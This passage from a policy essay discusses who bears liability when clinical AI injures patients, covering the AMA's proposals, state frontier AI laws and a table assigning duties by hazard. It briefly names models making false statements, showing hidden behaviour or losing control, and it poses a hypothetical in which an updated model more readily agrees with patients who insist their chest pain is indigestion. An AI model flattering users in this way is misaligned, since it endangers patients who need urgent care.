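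When a hospital uses AI, at least three parties may owe an injured patient compensation. A doctor is generally liable if a reasonably careful colleague would have acted differently and the difference caused the injury. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as running a tool with a broken link to the laboratory. A developer may be liable for a defective product, although American courts have not always treated software as a product.

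Contracts can shift this responsibility. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause makes the doctor legally responsible for catching the software's errors, even if the doctor lacks the time or information to do so.

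In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA would hold manufacturers and suppliers responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. It would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

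The AMA argued in a brief earlier that month that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Other groups that represent healthcare providers made a similar case to the FDA in October, saying that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the experiments on automation bias support part of their argument. Making doctors liable for errors they can't realistically catch does little to improve safety.

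Complete protection from liability would go too far, because it would weaken a doctor's reason to check the AI's recommendations. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. If the hospital's software failed to pass on the latest result, the hospital could have prevented the error. If the model received the result but didn't use it, the developer could have prevented it. If the screen showed a warning that a result was missing and the doctor approved the treatment anyway, the doctor should bear some of the responsibility.

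A supplier could also exploit the phrase "as intended" by instructing doctors to verify every output, then arguing that any doctor who missed an error had misused the product. If a statute protected the doctor while a contract protected the developer, the patient might have nobody to sue. Legislators should therefore protect doctors only if they also make another party liable and require it to carry insurance.

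### What frontier AI laws add

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that apply to the largest developers, whatever their models are for. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

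These laws cover things that health law mostly leaves out, such as a developer's plans to prevent theft of a model or loss of control over it. California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

But the laws are poorly suited to ordinary medical harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Bad medical advice is not on the list, and if a chatbot gave 1,000 people the same bad advice about chest pain, each case would probably count as a separate incident.

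Health law, by contrast, covers injuries to single patients, requires evidence of effectiveness for many devices, and applies to small companies as well as large ones. But it mostly regulates medical products and professionals, so it may not cover a general-purpose model until someone builds a medical device on it. State legislators could narrow this gap by requiring the audits of frontier developers to cover the medical advice their models give, provided that the auditors included clinicians.

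### Dividing duties by hazard

No single organisation can control every hazard. A sensible division gives each duty to whoever can best find and correct the fault.

| Hazard | Who should have the main duty | What the duty would require |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, agreement with users, or hidden behaviour in a model | The model's developer | Test each version, disclose the results and warn customers before updates |
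| A product that does not work for its stated use | The device maker, supervised by the device regulator | Show that the finished product helps the patients it is for |
| Patients unlike the training data, or staff who miss errors | The hospital | Test the product locally and measure how many errors staff catch |
| Bad advice from a general chatbot | The company that runs the chatbot | Test its responses to urgent symptoms, whatever its stated purpose |
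| Theft of a model or loss of control | The developer, under frontier AI law | Secure the model and report serious incidents |

Cases are difficult when one party's change creates work for another. Suppose a developer updates a general model that a device maker uses in a tool for assessing chest pain. The new version writes more clearly but is more likely to agree with patients who insist they only have indigestion. The developer can measure the increase in agreement but may not know that anyone uses the model for chest pain. The device maker has to repeat its tests, and the hospital has to check whether nurses now send fewer patients for an ECG.

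This works only if the developer shares information. The FDA has suggested that AI developers could send it confidential files on their models, including lists of known failures and promises to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to these files in their applications, but would still have to prove that their own products were safe. Submitting the files would be voluntary, and the agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose much. Device makers could demand the information in their contracts, though a small company has little bargaining power with a large AI developer. Legally requiring developers to announce updates would help more.

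When someone uses a consumer chatbot at home, no hospital checks whether it suits local conditions, so the company that runs it has to do that too. The company needs to know which emergency number works in the user's country and have useful advice for a person with chest pain who lives three hours from a hospital.
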